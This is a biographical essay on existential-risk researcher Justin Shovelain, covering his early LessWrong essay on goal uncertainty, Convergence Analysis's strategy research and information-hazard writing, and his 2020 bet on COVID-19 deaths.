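# Justin Shovelain: career and work in existential risk strategy

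## Education, the Singularity Institute and early work from 2009

Justin Shovelain is an American researcher who works on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its future potential. He and David Kristoffersson co-founded Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that grew out of a collaboration that began, by the organization's account, in 2017. His career in the field began in about 2009, among the people around the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. Few documents survive from that period, and most of what follows is based on a short profile he wrote, a recruitment notice and one blog post.

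The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into academic use in 2002. It is narrower than "catastrophe". The definition excludes a pandemic that kills a hundred million people if civilisation recovers, but it could include a permanent worldwide tyranny even if nobody dies.

The Singularity Institute was a small nonprofit concerned with one existential risk, artificial intelligence that outgrows human control. It changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2001, according to Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*. He worked there on Friendly AI (roughly, AI whose goals are reliably good for people) and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself to become more capable, according to Cato Unbound's contributor note, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He was also a leading member of LessWrong, a group blog about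 how to reason better, which opened in 2009 and was the institute's main recruiting ground. Effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good with limited money and time, did not yet have its name, but many of its later members were already reading LessWrong.

Shovelain writes in his LessWrong profile that he has a master's degree in computer science and bachelor's degrees in computer science, mathematics and physics. He does not name a university or give dates. He also lists the organisations he has worked with "over the last sixteen years": MIRI; the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning; EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series; and Founders Fund, a venture capital firm in San Francisco.

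Those sixteen years are the best available evidence of when Shovelain started. He has raised the figure over time, from a decade to fourteen years to sixteen, so he seems to keep it roughly current, and the newest post on his profile dates from May 2025. Counting back suggests he started in 2009, but the figure is a round number, so that could easily be a year out. CFAR dates from 2012 and EA Global from 2015, which leaves only the Singularity Institute and Founders Fund as places he could have begun. The institute is much more likely, since by December 2009 he was writing on LessWrong about the sort of problem it worked on.

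### The visiting fellows program

The Singularity Institute started a visiting fellows program in June 2009, in which volunteers stayed for between a week and three months to learn and work on projects. Anna Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, described the first summer, when fifteen LessWrong readers gathered in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and a list of projects meant to reduce existential risk. Her notice, posted at the start of December 2009, announced rolling admission in place of the fixed summer session. The institute paid for room and board, and for the flight if a fellow needed it, but offered no other stipend. One prospective applicant pointed out that a month without salary would be hard to manage.

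Some projects were research on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and anthropic inference (the study of what one can conclude from the fact that one exists to observe anything). Salamon also wanted papers that would start academic literatures on AI risk, for instance on how quickly an AI's abilities might grow, or on which kinds of goal system arise easily and how many of those would be foreign to human values. Other fellows would edit a forecasting website called The Uncertain Future, tidy the LessWrong wiki, or write good LessWrong posts.

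Salamon set three requirements for applicants: the ability to get things done, a serious wish to be rational, and a passion for reducing existential risk. She also listed many optional strengths, from legal training and web design to "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy". The application was deliberately informal, an email with a few lines about motives and skills. She urged people who doubted they were good enough to write anyway, because losing a capable person would be much worse than reading one more application.

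She had reason to press the point, because several readers had said that an older page by Yudkowsky put them off. They said this in the comments under *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the LessWrong version of the notice. In the older page, Yudkowsky warned would-be programmers of a Friendly AI that the best programmers on the planet might not be good enough. He replied that the warning applied to the final programming team, not to everyone who might work for the institute, and agreed that the page needed updating.

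According to the same comments, one fellow, a software developer from Sweden, spent five weeks of his holiday at the house that summer. He worked on The Uncertain Future and the website of the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, helped with papers, read a great deal and argued about strange decision theories. By December he had returned, mostly to find a programming job in the Bay Area so that he could donate part of his pay. Another participant had gone as a summer intern and had since returned as a volunteer, mostly to write, including academic papers. The program evidently drew people into a community and a career at least as much as it served as a research group.

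When an eighteen-year-old who had left high school asked what he should study to become useful, Salamon told him to work on his rationality, learn people skills and become reliable at finishing things. Salamon also advised him to learn one of mathematics, physics or programming, all of which Shovelain had studied, or possibly analytic philosophy, because these subjects teach useful habits of thought.

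Shovelain may have been a visiting fellow, but this is only a reasonable guess. Salamon named no participants in her notice, and Shovelain's profile lists MIRI without a role or a date. Three days after the call went out, he posted an essay about goal systems on LessWrong. The list of projects included both LessWrong posts and questions about goal systems, and he later described the essay as an "uncomfortable writing task" that he had wanted off his plate. But many LessWrong regulars wrote about such topics from home, and he could have found the essay burdensome even if the institute hadn't asked for it.

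### "Intuitive supergoal uncertainty"

Shovelain's essay *Intuitive supergoal uncertainty* appeared on 4 December 2009. It begins with the feeling, which he took to be common, that our most fundamental goals are somehow uncertain. He wanted to know what produces this feeling and what, if anything, it could mean.

To ask the question, Shovelain needed a word for a person's top-level goals, as opposed to the goals of a particular task. Someone catches the bus to get to work, and works for the sake of something else, but the chain presumably stops somewhere. He borrowed "supergoal" from Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), jokingly apologizing to Yudkowsky for digging up an old document. Economists and AI researchers would use "utility function", a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Shovelain avoided that term because he did not want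 to assume that people's ultimate aims have that form.

His model of goal uncertainty has two parts. An agent is uncertain about its goals when it has a set of possible goals with a weight on each, and also some mechanism that can shift weight from one goal to another. He argued for each part by taking it away. Without the weights, the agent has several goals and no way to compare actions that serve different ones, so it cannot choose coherently. Without the mechanism, the weights never move, and the agent might as well have a single goal. If the candidate goals give an outcome *s* the utilities U₁(s), U₂(s) and so on, and the weights are w₁, w₂ and so on, then the agent behaves exactly as if it had the one fixed utility function

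U(s) = w₁U₁(s) + w₂U₂(s) + … + wₙUₙ(s).

An agent like that has complicated tastes, but it isn't uncertain about anything. So the definition has to include the possibility that the agent changes its mind.

This is a neat argument, and a small example shows what it gets right. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to goals A and B. It can choose an option worth 10 under A and 0 under B, the reverse, or a compromise worth 6 under both. The weighted sums are 5, 5 and 6, so it chooses the compromise. Suppose instead that next week all the weight will move to one goal or the other, with even odds. If the agent cares about whichever goal wins, it should wait, because it can then choose the option worth 10 under that goal. It would gain nothing by waiting if the weights were fixed.

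Shovelain's definition covers both an agent that treats a change in its goal weights as learning and one that treats it as damage. The example's conclusion depended on the first kind, an agent that "cares about whichever goal wins". An agent that judges the future by its present weights sees that waiting leads to one of the lopsided options, which it currently scores at 5, so it will take the compromise now and try to prevent the shift. The agent that learns can also be redescribed as having always had a single goal, "do what the right goal requires", with ordinary uncertainty about a fact. It therefore isn't obvious that goal uncertainty is the separate concept he was after. A mechanism for changing the weights seems necessary for goal uncertainty but probably isn't sufficient.

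A second difficulty is that Shovelain refuses to assume that supergoals are utility functions, yet relies on the "constituent goals' utilities" to show that fixed weights collapse into one goal. If the goals have no utilities, there is nothing to add up. Even if they do, the sum is meaningful only when the utilities share a scale. If all of B's utilities were multiplied by ten, the agent in the example would drop the compromise and choose B's favourite, though neither goal would have changed in substance. Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty call this the problem of comparing value across theories, and it has no agreed solution.

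The rest of the essay is less systematic. Shovelain said he would explore the intuition "naturalistically", and later explained that he meant something like noting whatever he came across, as people described animals before there was a taxonomy. One explanation he offered is social. Even people without religion live in a society that inclines them towards moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anybody thinks. Someone who half believes this will feel that there is a right answer about what to want, and that he may have got it wrong. Shovelain did not endorse moral realism himself. He wrote in the comments that he would be very surprised if it were true, but that he stopped short of calling it an illusion because of "unknown unknowns".

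He ended with questions for a later post. He asked how supergoal uncertainty affects bounded utility functions, which put a ceiling on how good an outcome can be. Any weight at all on a goal without a ceiling makes the weighted sum unbounded too, so a goal the agent barely believes in could dominate its choices. He asked the same about negative utilitarianism, on which only the reduction of suffering counts. He also had "a vague wisp of an idea" for combining supergoal uncertainty with two new theories, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and LessWrong contributor Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Both address how an agent should choose when other agents can predict or copy its reasoning. They were hard to build on in 2009. In the discussion of Salamon's call, Dai complained that Yudkowsky had explained the timeless theory well enough to inspire research but not in enough detail for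 anyone to look for its flaws.

### How readers answered

Readers' first problem was the prose. One called the essay "incredibly dense and convoluted", said he did not know what it was about, and told Shovelain that he needed to define supergoal uncertainty before doing anything else with it. He also thought Shovelain had misused the word "reification", even by the standards of the most obscure continental philosophy. Still, he suspected the essay had interesting ideas in it somewhere.

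Shovelain defended the word by citing its sense in computer science, where to reify something is to make explicit, and open to manipulation, what had been implicit. He mostly accepted the criticism of his writing. He said that three LessWrong readers had found a draft somewhat obscure but understandable, and that he had probably tried to fit too much into one post. He was "not a natural writer", he said, and had written more words in proofs than in everything else put together. But he maintained that people do argue about what their life goals should be, and that anyone who wants to verify that an AI is provably Friendly will have to deal with uncertainty about fundamental goals, explicitly or not.

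A commenter called rhollerith, by contrast, followed the first five paragraphs without rereading, apart from one sentence that took him a few minutes, and he thought the definition was there and quite clear. He added that he had done a lot of mathematics, including a lot that required him to frame his own definitions. The two reactions are compatible because the model's definition of its subject takes up only two sentences and is as compressed as a proof, so a reader without mathematical training could easily miss it.

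Rhollerith had also said he was "72% confident" that he understood the difficult sentence, and Shovelain confirmed that he had understood it. Commenters spent much of the thread debating whether anyone could justify two significant figures for such an estimate, so the essay got less scrutiny than one would expect from the number of comments.

Two readers did address the substance. One proposed that the feeling of goal uncertainty comes from fast-changing ideas that infect people, from side effects of having a flexible brain, or from other malfunctions. If he was right, the feeling is no evidence that our goals really are uncertain, and a model of the uncertainty would only describe a malfunction. Another suggested trying the problem on *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 nerve cells whose connections biologists have mapped. He argued that if we cannot work out what the worm ultimately wants,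 we have no hope with humans. Somebody replied that the worm may have no supergoal, since it would gain little from having one encoded in its nervous system, and that the line between what a creature wants for its own sake and what it wants as a means depends partly on the observer. That reply is a more serious objection than the complaints about style, because Shovelain's model assumes a set of candidate supergoals and doesn't include a way to tell whether an agent has any.

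### Work up to 2017

The profile is almost the only source for the years between this essay and the collaboration with Kristoffersson. In it, Shovelain describes his work over the whole sixteen years as "EA strategy, fundraising, networking, teaching, cognitive enhancement, and AI safety research". He doesn't match any of this to an organisation, though the teaching may have been for CFAR and the networking for EA Global. He also doesn't explain what he did for Founders Fund, the only one of the four organisations that is an investor rather than a charity. He seems to have moved among the institutions of a small community and done whatever they needed, with research as one task among several.

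## Founding Convergence Analysis and the case for strategy research

In 2017 Shovelain began working with David Kristoffersson on existential risk strategy, the question of what to do about existential risks and in what order. Kristoffersson, who came from the software industry, became chief executive of Convergence. The two were also on the strategy team of what Kristoffersson calls "AISC 1", presumably the first AI Safety Camp, a program in which small teams try out research on AI risk.

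According to Convergence Analysis's own history, the collaboration lasted until 2021, involved a varied group of other people and published only some of its findings. Shovelain wrote in a comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that he and Kristoffersson had founded an organization because "we need a lot more strategy research". He considered cause prioritization, which compares problems to decide which deserve money and effort, one of the most important kinds of strategy research. He called Convergence small and relatively new, and hoped that other groups would take up the same work.

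### Registration and early money

The nonprofit dates from 2018, according to *Program areas at Convergence Analysis*, its entry in Cause IQ's database of American charities. Siviq's *Convergence Analysis*, a compilation of the nonprofit's tax filings, places it in Berkeley and lists $500 in revenue and no spending for 2019. Revenue rose to $173,645 in 2020 and $809,396 in 2021, but spending was only $15,186 and $59,756. Over those three years the nonprofit spent less than 8% of its income, so the research must have run mostly on volunteer time, savings or money that never passed through its accounts.

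Grantable's *Convergence Analysis*, which also draws on tax filings, lists two 2020 grants, $39,282 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $84,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. Founders Pledge gave another $233,000 in 2021 for several projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists a further $74,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Convergence was the charity that was to receive this grant for Modeling Cooperation, a project that builds quantitative models of competition between AI developers.

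These sums total $197,282, more than the nonprofit's revenue for all of 2020, so they can't all be separate income for that year. Either some of Tallinn's money reached Convergence through one of the other two funders, or it arrived after December or not at all. The fund warned that some grants on its list might fall through.

### What strategy research is

Siebe Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson set out the full argument for the organization in their 2019 paper *A case for strategy research*. Rozendal wrote it as a research assistant for Convergence, Shovelain provided many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did much of the editing. The nonprofit spent nothing that year, so Rozendal either worked unpaid or was paid from another source.

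"A Case for Strategy Research" sorts research by how directly it guides action. Values research, which is roughly the same as ethics, is about what to care about, and it produces a high-level goal such as minimizing existential risk. Strategy research takes that goal as given, and the paper defines it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". Tactics research takes a strategic plan as given and is about how to carry out part of it.

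Their example of a strategic question is how to divide money and people among existential risks, given how likely each one is and how soon it might arrive. If the resulting plan includes the subgoal of reducing competition over human-level AI, then how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI development is a tactical question. An answer to the tactical question is easier to act on, but it is much less useful if the danger turns out not to come from competition between states.

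Two other kinds of research support this work. Informing research gathers facts about the world. In the example, someone has to estimate the size and timing of each risk before a rule for dividing the money can produce a plan. Improvement research makes the other kinds work better, for instance by borrowing a model from economics or examining how far moral philosophers should trust their intuitions.

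The authors admit that the categories overlap, and they prefer a "broad" definition that counts informing research as strategy research when it is done for the sake of strategy. This is reasonable, but it makes their main claim harder to dispute, because almost anyone can agree that the field needs more strategy research if the term also covers fact-finding about when dangerous technologies will arrive.

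### Why they wanted more of it

The paper starts from "strategic uncertainty", meaning that people who want to reduce existential risk don't know which actions help, which do nothing and which do harm. With strategic clarity, they would know the relevant actors, the available actions and their possible consequences, and how to combine actions into plans and rank the plans. They would also know that they had missed nothing important. According to the paper, the field had only a basic understanding of each of these. A commenter asked whether the authors had found any field with strategic clarity, and nobody answered. If no field has it, then its absence in existential risk doesn't show that existential risk is unusually in need of strategy.

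Their open questions are better evidence for the value of strategy research, because the answers could redirect a lot of effort. They ask how existential risk is spread over its possible causes, when AI might take off, and how likely civilization is to recover from a collapse. If recovery were nearly certain, for example, a collapse would be a catastrophe but probably not an existential one, and the field would have much less reason to spend money on preventing it. They also point to past successes, since priorities changed greatly once people realized that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks.

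They also argue that uncertainty makes action riskier than research. Someone who approaches the wrong policymakers, or approaches the right ones badly, could make governments less likely to take existential risk seriously, and that would be hard to undo. Strategy research gives general advice several steps away from implementation, so there are more chances to catch a mistake. However, tactics depend on strategy in their own scheme, so an uncaught strategic error will spread to everything built on it.

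Rozendal later narrowed the claim about action after an EA Forum reader pointed out that one can learn a lot by working in government or interviewing officials without recommending anything. He agreed and said the paper should have referred to "affecting" or "changing" the environment rather than interacting with it.

"A case for strategy research" calls strategy research neglected as well as important, but doesn't count the people or money already in it. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, told the authors he had heard of a "fair bit" of private AI strategy work at places like OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One author, apparently Rozendal, conceded that the three weren't very well connected to those discussions, and hoped to find out how much of the work was explicit research rather than people talking.

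### The s-curve

The paper also models how the value of research changes as a field matures. In this model, the cumulative value of each level of research follows an s-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Strategy research starts slowly because people who are unsure of their values can't tell which questions matter, and because nobody has yet untangled the problems. Progress speeds up later, as each answer suggests several new questions. Eventually researchers have solved the big questions or found them intractable, and extra effort does more good at the level of tactics. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends working at the highest level where new findings would still make the most difference.

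They give no equation, but if the curve is a logistic, the simplest s-curve, the value of a little more research is proportional to V(1 − V), where V is the share of its eventual value that a level of research has already delivered. This is 0.25 when V is 0.5, but only 0.0475 when V is 0.05 or 0.95.

The authors argue that strategy research is valuable because the field is immature, but on their own model, the next piece of work in a very immature field adds little. They could reply that the field was already entering the steep part of the curve, or that somebody has to get through the slow part to reach it. The second reply fits what they say about early research, but it means that most of the value lies in later work that may not happen. Slow progress also looks much the same at either end of the curve, so nobody can use it to tell whether a field is about to speed up or has few answers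 left to find.

### When action should not wait

The authors wanted some people to keep working on ethics, tactics and implementation while the strategy was still being developed, partly because trying things out can answer strategic questions. They also described circumstances in which people might have to act before the strategy was ready.

If something like human-level AI is likely to arrive soon, acting on the current best guess is probably better than building a strategy from the top down. If the field already has enough usable knowledge but too few people willing and able to act on it, lobbying and coalition building are better uses of resources, and since these can take decades, it helps to start early. Finally, another actor may be about to do something hard to reverse, such as introducing a premature national AI policy. "A Case for Strategy Research" favors first trying to persuade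 that actor to hold back. If that fails, it might be right to step in and limit the damage, even if everyone would have been better off had nobody acted.

In 2019 they leaned towards more research because they were very uncertain about when the various risks would arrive, and they thought hasty measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, were often harmful in the long term. By 2024 Convergence Analysis was writing that timelines to advanced AI had shortened, which by the 2019 reasoning strengthens the case for acting on best guesses.

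### Objections from readers

Several readers doubted that people should do this kind of work in public. The authors had warned of information hazards, the risks of harm from spreading true information, and had recommended sharing ideas only where these did not arise. One commenter argued that public strategy research is probably harmful on balance, because good work runs into information hazards and bad work creates confusion. An author offered two counterexamples, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and the paper on the unilateralist's curse (when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one tends to take it). The commenter replied that neither had come out of a public process. That seems right about these two works, and it counts against the authors' advice that researchers should post provisional ideas for others to improve. In response to the general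 worry, Kristoffersson said that if people could publicly discuss *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on AI risk, they could also publicly discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy.

Another reader asked why strategy research should be valuable when people are so bad at prediction in most of the relevant fields. Convergence replied that better prediction requires strategy research. This leaves the question mostly unanswered, since the reader doubted whether such research could succeed at all.

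Rozendal and colleagues admitted that strategy projects are also hard for donors to assess, even after they end, because their consequences are hard to trace. They also admitted that a number of projects are very likely a waste of resources. They recommended "hits-based giving", in which a donor accepts many failures for a few large successes. A commenter agreed that donors would find such abstract work very hard to evaluate, and expected them to rely on arguments that large numbers of people can understand. The same commenter wanted the richest donors to occasionally spend a million dollars on ideas most people think are crazy. Someone else objected that this makes sense only if the average project does good, which one shouldn't assume in a complex system. The objection also applies to hits-based giving, but Rozendal and colleagues didn't join the exchange.

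The most detailed criticism came from an EA Forum commenter named Max. He thought there was little room for strategy research done without data or tactics, and that effective altruists had already done most of what was possible for existential risk. He doubted that outside researchers could work out how to allocate resources between risks by "sitting at their desks". Rozendal replied that his next project was almost exactly that. Max also asked which past strategy research the authors considered valuable, and how they planned to do more of it.

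Kristoffersson conceded that the three levels glossed over a lot of movement back and forth, and that strategy research can't do entirely without tactics and data. He was considering writing a list of concrete projects and a research agenda. But he thought researchers were "just scratching the surface", and he pointed out that the idea of existential risk reduction had come from something he would call research. Max placed the field near the top of the s-curve, while Kristoffersson placed it near the bottom. Max said Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so "sooner rather than later", but added that foundational research may need time.

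### The four components

On 30 January 2020 Michael Aird, Shovelain and colleagues published a follow-up, *Four components of strategy research*. It is a guide to method rather than the list of projects Kristoffersson had in mind. It divides the work into mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritizing between strategies, usually in that order but with some moving back and forth.

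Mapping means listing the available interventions and their possible consequences, including ways they could backfire. The paper suggests looking for options between the known ones, beyond them or "perpendicular" to them. Constructing means combining interventions and putting them in order. In the paper's example, funding PhDs in biosecurity, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than separately, and the order matters. Modelling means estimating what each package would cause, partly by looking at what similar strategies did in the past. Prioritizing means comparing the packages by expected value. The paper suggests this step can be very valuable because the best strategies are probably far better than typical ones.

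Constructing strategies is hard because the number of possible strategies grows so quickly with the number of interventions. There are 15 ways to choose one or more of three interventions and put them in order. With ten interventions there are 9,864,100, not counting strategies that run some of them in parallel. Nobody can model that many, so people will have to discard most strategies by judgement before estimating any expected values. The paper includes useful questions for this stage, such as which interventions would support each other and which would create friction, but no method for answering them.

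They apply the same four components at a more concrete level to tactics research, such as whether to recruit AI safety researchers by email or through personal contact. They concede that there is no clear line between a strategy and an intervention, since every intervention consists of smaller steps.

One reader found this fairly intuitive and asked what was new. Someone replied, giving a personal view rather than Convergence Analysis's, that good models often seem intuitive because they make explicit what people already half know. Their example was that buyers buy more when things are cheaper, an obvious idea that economists have used to reach conclusions that aren't obvious. The follow-up contains no comparably surprising conclusion.

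## Work with Michael Aird and the COVID-19 bet in 2020

Michael Aird, whom Shovelain called Convergence's "Researcher/Writer", wrote much of what the organization published in 2020. He worked there from at least late January to 20 July, judging by the dates on his work. The acknowledgements suggest that Shovelain supplied ideas and early drafts, sometimes with other people, and that Aird turned them into finished posts, on which Shovelain and Kristoffersson then commented. This was probably a good arrangement, given what readers had said about Shovelain's prose in 2009. The 2020 posts are long and cautious, but they define their terms and give plenty of examples.

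Aird and Shovelain didn't claim much originality for the pieces they wrote together. Convergence Analysis introduced one, a set of causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe, as a "somewhat novel way of collecting and framing" existing or intuitive ideas, and that description fits most of the others.

### Downside risks and information hazards

As part of its strategy research, Convergence Analysis published a series between February and June 2020 on well-meant actions that do harm. *Information hazards and downside risks*, which introduced the series, gave its aims as clarifying the two concepts, showing how they relate and suggesting rules of thumb for handling them.

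In these posts, a downside risk is the chance of a bad effect from something that is good overall, or that people expected or intended to be good. An information hazard, a concept from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), is a risk of harm from true information. Convergence related the two by classifying an action's effects as good or bad and as intended or unintended. Downside risks are possible effects that are both bad and unintended. Some information hazards fit this description, as when a biologist publishes the genome of a deadly virus and a terrorist uses it. Others are not downside risks because the harm is intended, as when a weapons designer gives his own army the plans for a bomb. Many downside risks do not involve information, such as the risk that a new project draws money away from a better one.

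One of the examples is a computer science student who is thinking of becoming an AI safety researcher. She hopes to make progress towards safe AI, and to earn a good salary and donate part of it. Both effects are good and intended, though only the first comes from sharing information. She will probably also have interesting conversations, which is a good effect but not why she is considering the career. Her research might also produce insights that make AI more capable in general, which could improve medical diagnosis but could also bring unsafe AI sooner. Hastening unsafe AI would be a bad, unintended effect of true information, so it is both a downside risk and an information hazard. It could be large enough to make the career harmful on balance.

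Suppose she takes the job and comes across such an insight. In *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do*, Convergence Analysis gives a quick test for whether she needs to worry. She doesn't if the information is unrelated to advanced technology and catastrophic risks. Hers is related, so she asks how "potent" it is, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If it is potent, she asks how many others already know it or soon will. If many do, keeping quiet achieves little, and she should work on preventing the harm itself. Governments do this when they control access to nuclear materials, since it is far too late to hide that nuclear bombs are possible. If few others know the insight or soon will, she should think hard about whether to develop or share it.

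The post lists her options, very roughly from mildest to most drastic. She can publish as usual, finish the work but keep it private, or stop and think. She can describe it in dry language to attract less of the wrong kind of attention, publish only the safe part, or show it to a few trusted colleagues. She can also drop the research, check discreetly whether anyone else is pursuing it, or destroy her notes and stop recommending the papers that led her to it. Convergence left the hard part, how to choose among these options, to future work.

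The question about how many people know something also needs a qualification, because it matters who those people are. In another of Convergence's examples, someone reads about a dangerous technology in academic journals and warns national security officials about it, which makes it more likely that someone will turn it into a weapon. The warning mattered because the officials didn't already know about the technology. A simple count of the people who knew might have suggested that repeating the information would do little harm, since it was already public. The test is also meant for individuals, so it is vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, in which one optimist can publish what nine other researchers keep quiet. Consulting colleagues would help, but it is only one option on the list.

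An idea can also start out harmless and become harmful as people repeat it. Convergence Analysis called this a "memetic downside risk". It argued that ideas tend to become simpler, more striking, more useful and more useful-looking, because people remember and pass on those versions. Its main example is "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate more. The career advice charity 80,000 Hours popularized the idea but always thought only a minority of people should do it. The simpler version spread better, and the charity came to believe that its reputation for this one piece of advice had put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

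Even real improvements such as better research methods can do harm, because they spread when they work and speed up dangerous technologies along with everything else. Convergence recommended caution about what to communicate, and often favored academic papers and face-to-face conversation over the mass media. It admitted that many of its claims were speculative, and asked for evidence on how often ideas change in these ways and how often those changes do harm. Without that evidence, it is hard to know whether the advice is worth following, since avoiding the mass media also means reaching fewer readers.

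### Benevolence, intelligence and power

Another response to hazardous information is to improve the people who might use it. In *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, Aird and Shovelain (2020) extended this idea to any action that affects the long-term future by changing what other people do. An "actor" can be a person, a government, a company or humanity as a whole. Its benevolence is how well its values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Its intelligence includes true beliefs and reasoning ability, and its power is everything else that helps it carry out a plan, such as money, political office, charm or physical force.

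Aird and Shovelain argued that making an actor more benevolent is almost always good, but making it more intelligent is good only if it is already benevolent enough. Making it more powerful is good only if it is both benevolent and intelligent enough. They imagined the leader of a group on an island with a lush forest and a pit of lava. A kind leader who is wrong about where the forest is may lead people into the lava, and more of them will end up there if he is more persuasive and better supplied.

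As an invented example, suppose an actor's effect on the future is its power multiplied by the quality of its plan, which is negative if the plan is harmful. A well-meaning government with power 3 and a misguided plan of quality −2 has an effect of −6. Doubling its power would make the effect −12, while better information might instead raise the plan's quality to 1, for an effect of 3. But if the government had bad aims, better information would help it find a more harmful plan, perhaps of quality −4, and the effect would also be −12.

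They thought it could be good to help policymakers gain influence if those policymakers want to benefit all countries and generations and understand the risks of new technology. It could be bad to help equally well-meaning policymakers who want to do this by speeding up all technology as much as possible. How benevolent someone needs to be depends on the kind of help. A self-interested dictatorship could probably learn about global priorities research without much danger, but not about biotechnology. They didn't know where the thresholds lay, so the framework is more useful for raising concerns about a particular grant or workshop than for settling them.

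The argument is close to differential progress, which means speeding up developments that improve safety relative to dangerous ones. In *What are information hazards*, Aird described this as a generalization of Bostrom's "differential technological development", which covers only technologies. Differential progress is about what to advance, while the July framework is about whom to help, but they often lead to the same advice, such as training AI safety researchers rather than AI researchers in general. The framework is not much use for judging someone who designs a vaccine platform herself, which differential progress clearly favors, because the benefit doesn't depend mainly on changing other people's behavior. Aird and Shovelain considered this a minor limitation, since most attempts to improve the future work through other people.

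Carl Shulman, who also researches existential risk, objected to the way they used "power". The word suggests something equally useful for any goal, but many resources help some goals much more than others. A charity evaluator such as GiveWell can gain a lot of influence over donors, yet it couldn't send most of them to charities that had failed in good randomized trials. Rigorous scientific norms similarly give prestige to researchers with real results and make it harder to use that prestige to push false ones. Shulman wanted altruists to give special weight to tools that favor correct views, such as science, debate and betting. Stefan Schubert, whose earlier talk had presented a similar model, concluded that one could build institutions that help anybody do good, instead of choosing which people to make powerful.

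Aird agreed and edited the post, but said that the framework "technically" covered the point, because it defines power as whatever helps an actor carry out its plans. This is true, but it makes the framework harder to apply, because the same resource can give different amounts of power to people with different plans, and one has to know those plans to say who has become more powerful. Aird also accepted a commenter's suggestion that an actor's incentives should count as part of its benevolence, but conceded that it wasn't "a super clean fit".

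Another reader, Marisa Jurczyk, asked how easy it is to change each of the three qualities, and suspected benevolence is the hardest. The ranking, with benevolence first and power last, assumes all three are equally easy to change. If Jurczyk was right, a donor who accepts the rest of the argument could still do more good by giving well-meaning people better information.

### The bet on the coronavirus

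Six months earlier, Shovelain had made a public bet of the kind Shulman recommended. In late January 2020 an EA Forum post, *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, put the chance of more than 50 million deaths within a year at over 2%. In the comments, Shovelain estimated that a randomly selected person had about a 1 in 300 chance of dying of the virus. He multiplied the chances of a worldwide pandemic (1/3), of catching the virus in one (1/3) and of dying from it once infected (1/30).

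He then revised two of the numbers upwards. If each patient infects two others, the virus keeps spreading until about half the population is immune, so he raised the chance of infection to 1/2. To account for a possible ventilator shortage, he assumed a 50% chance that about 29% of patients would need scarce equipment and half of those would die without it. Averaging this with his original figure gave a fatality rate of 9%. His new estimate of the overall chance of death was about 1 in 67, or roughly 116 million expected deaths. Shovelain called the result "pretty grim" and hoped he had missed something.

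A reader named Sean thought the estimate was at least ten times too high and offered a bet. Shovelain would win if the virus had killed more than 1 in 670 people, or 11.6 million, by 28 January 2021. He staked £50 against Sean's £250, so the bet was worth taking if he put the chance of that many deaths above one in six.

Another commenter doubted that the bet was a good one for Shovelain. His estimate was an average, and a few terrible scenarios can pull an average far above what is likely to happen. He also gave a two-thirds chance of no pandemic. This objection works only if at least half of the pandemics he had in mind would kill fewer than 11.6 million people, since half of one third is one sixth. With a fatality rate of 9%, a pandemic would pass that mark once 1.7% of the world had caught the virus. By his own numbers, his chance of winning was close to one in three and the bet was a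 good one.

Sean nevertheless thought the criticism fair and offered better terms. Shovelain could have odds of 10 to 1, or keep 5 to 1 with a threshold fifty times below his estimate instead of ten times. He took the 10 to 1 odds, staking £50 against £500, which lowered the break-even probability to one in eleven.

Shovelain lost, at least on the official count, which was about 2.2 million confirmed deaths when the year was up. Sean had offered to wait two more years for better data if the toll was uncertain and within a factor of ten of the threshold, but the World Health Organization's later estimate of about 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020 was still far too low for Shovelain to win. The thread has no record of a payment. Under the terms Shovelain turned down, the threshold would have been about 2.3 million, and he would probably have won on the excess-death figures.

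Shovelain's main mistake was overestimating the fatality rate, which he revised from about 3% to 9%. *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak*, as the original post was later titled, had also overestimated it, and its author wrote in a review nearly two years later that the true rate was below 1%. Shovelain was right to take a pandemic seriously, and if anything one in three was too low a probability. Commenters had also pointed out that a very deadly virus would make governments and individuals take more precautions. Shovelain agreed but didn't know how to include this in the calculation.

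### Why he accepted

Shovelain said his "hand was forced" once Sean had offered the bet, and he gave three reasons. He wanted people to take the virus seriously and build their own models of it, and feared they wouldn't if he backed down. He also thought that holding people accountable for their stated beliefs generally improves a group's thinking. Finally, he hoped the attention would lead readers to take sensible precautions, and that some of them might have the influence or expertise to affect the outbreak.

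Still, he wrote that he would rather bet on less grim things and wouldn't have proposed this bet himself. He also preferred exchanging detailed models to betting on vague intuitions. But he thought people should make predictions about things that matter, including grim ones, and that anyone who bets on those should make their motives clear and consider how the bet looks to others.

Sean's motive was nearly the opposite of Shovelain's third. He had seen many alarmist claims about the virus, and worried that they would cause panic and make people ignore the next warning. In Convergence's terms, these are downside risks of raising the alarm. He didn't count Shovelain's estimate among the alarmist claims, because he thought it was clearly reasoned, though on the severe side. He planned to give any winnings to charity.

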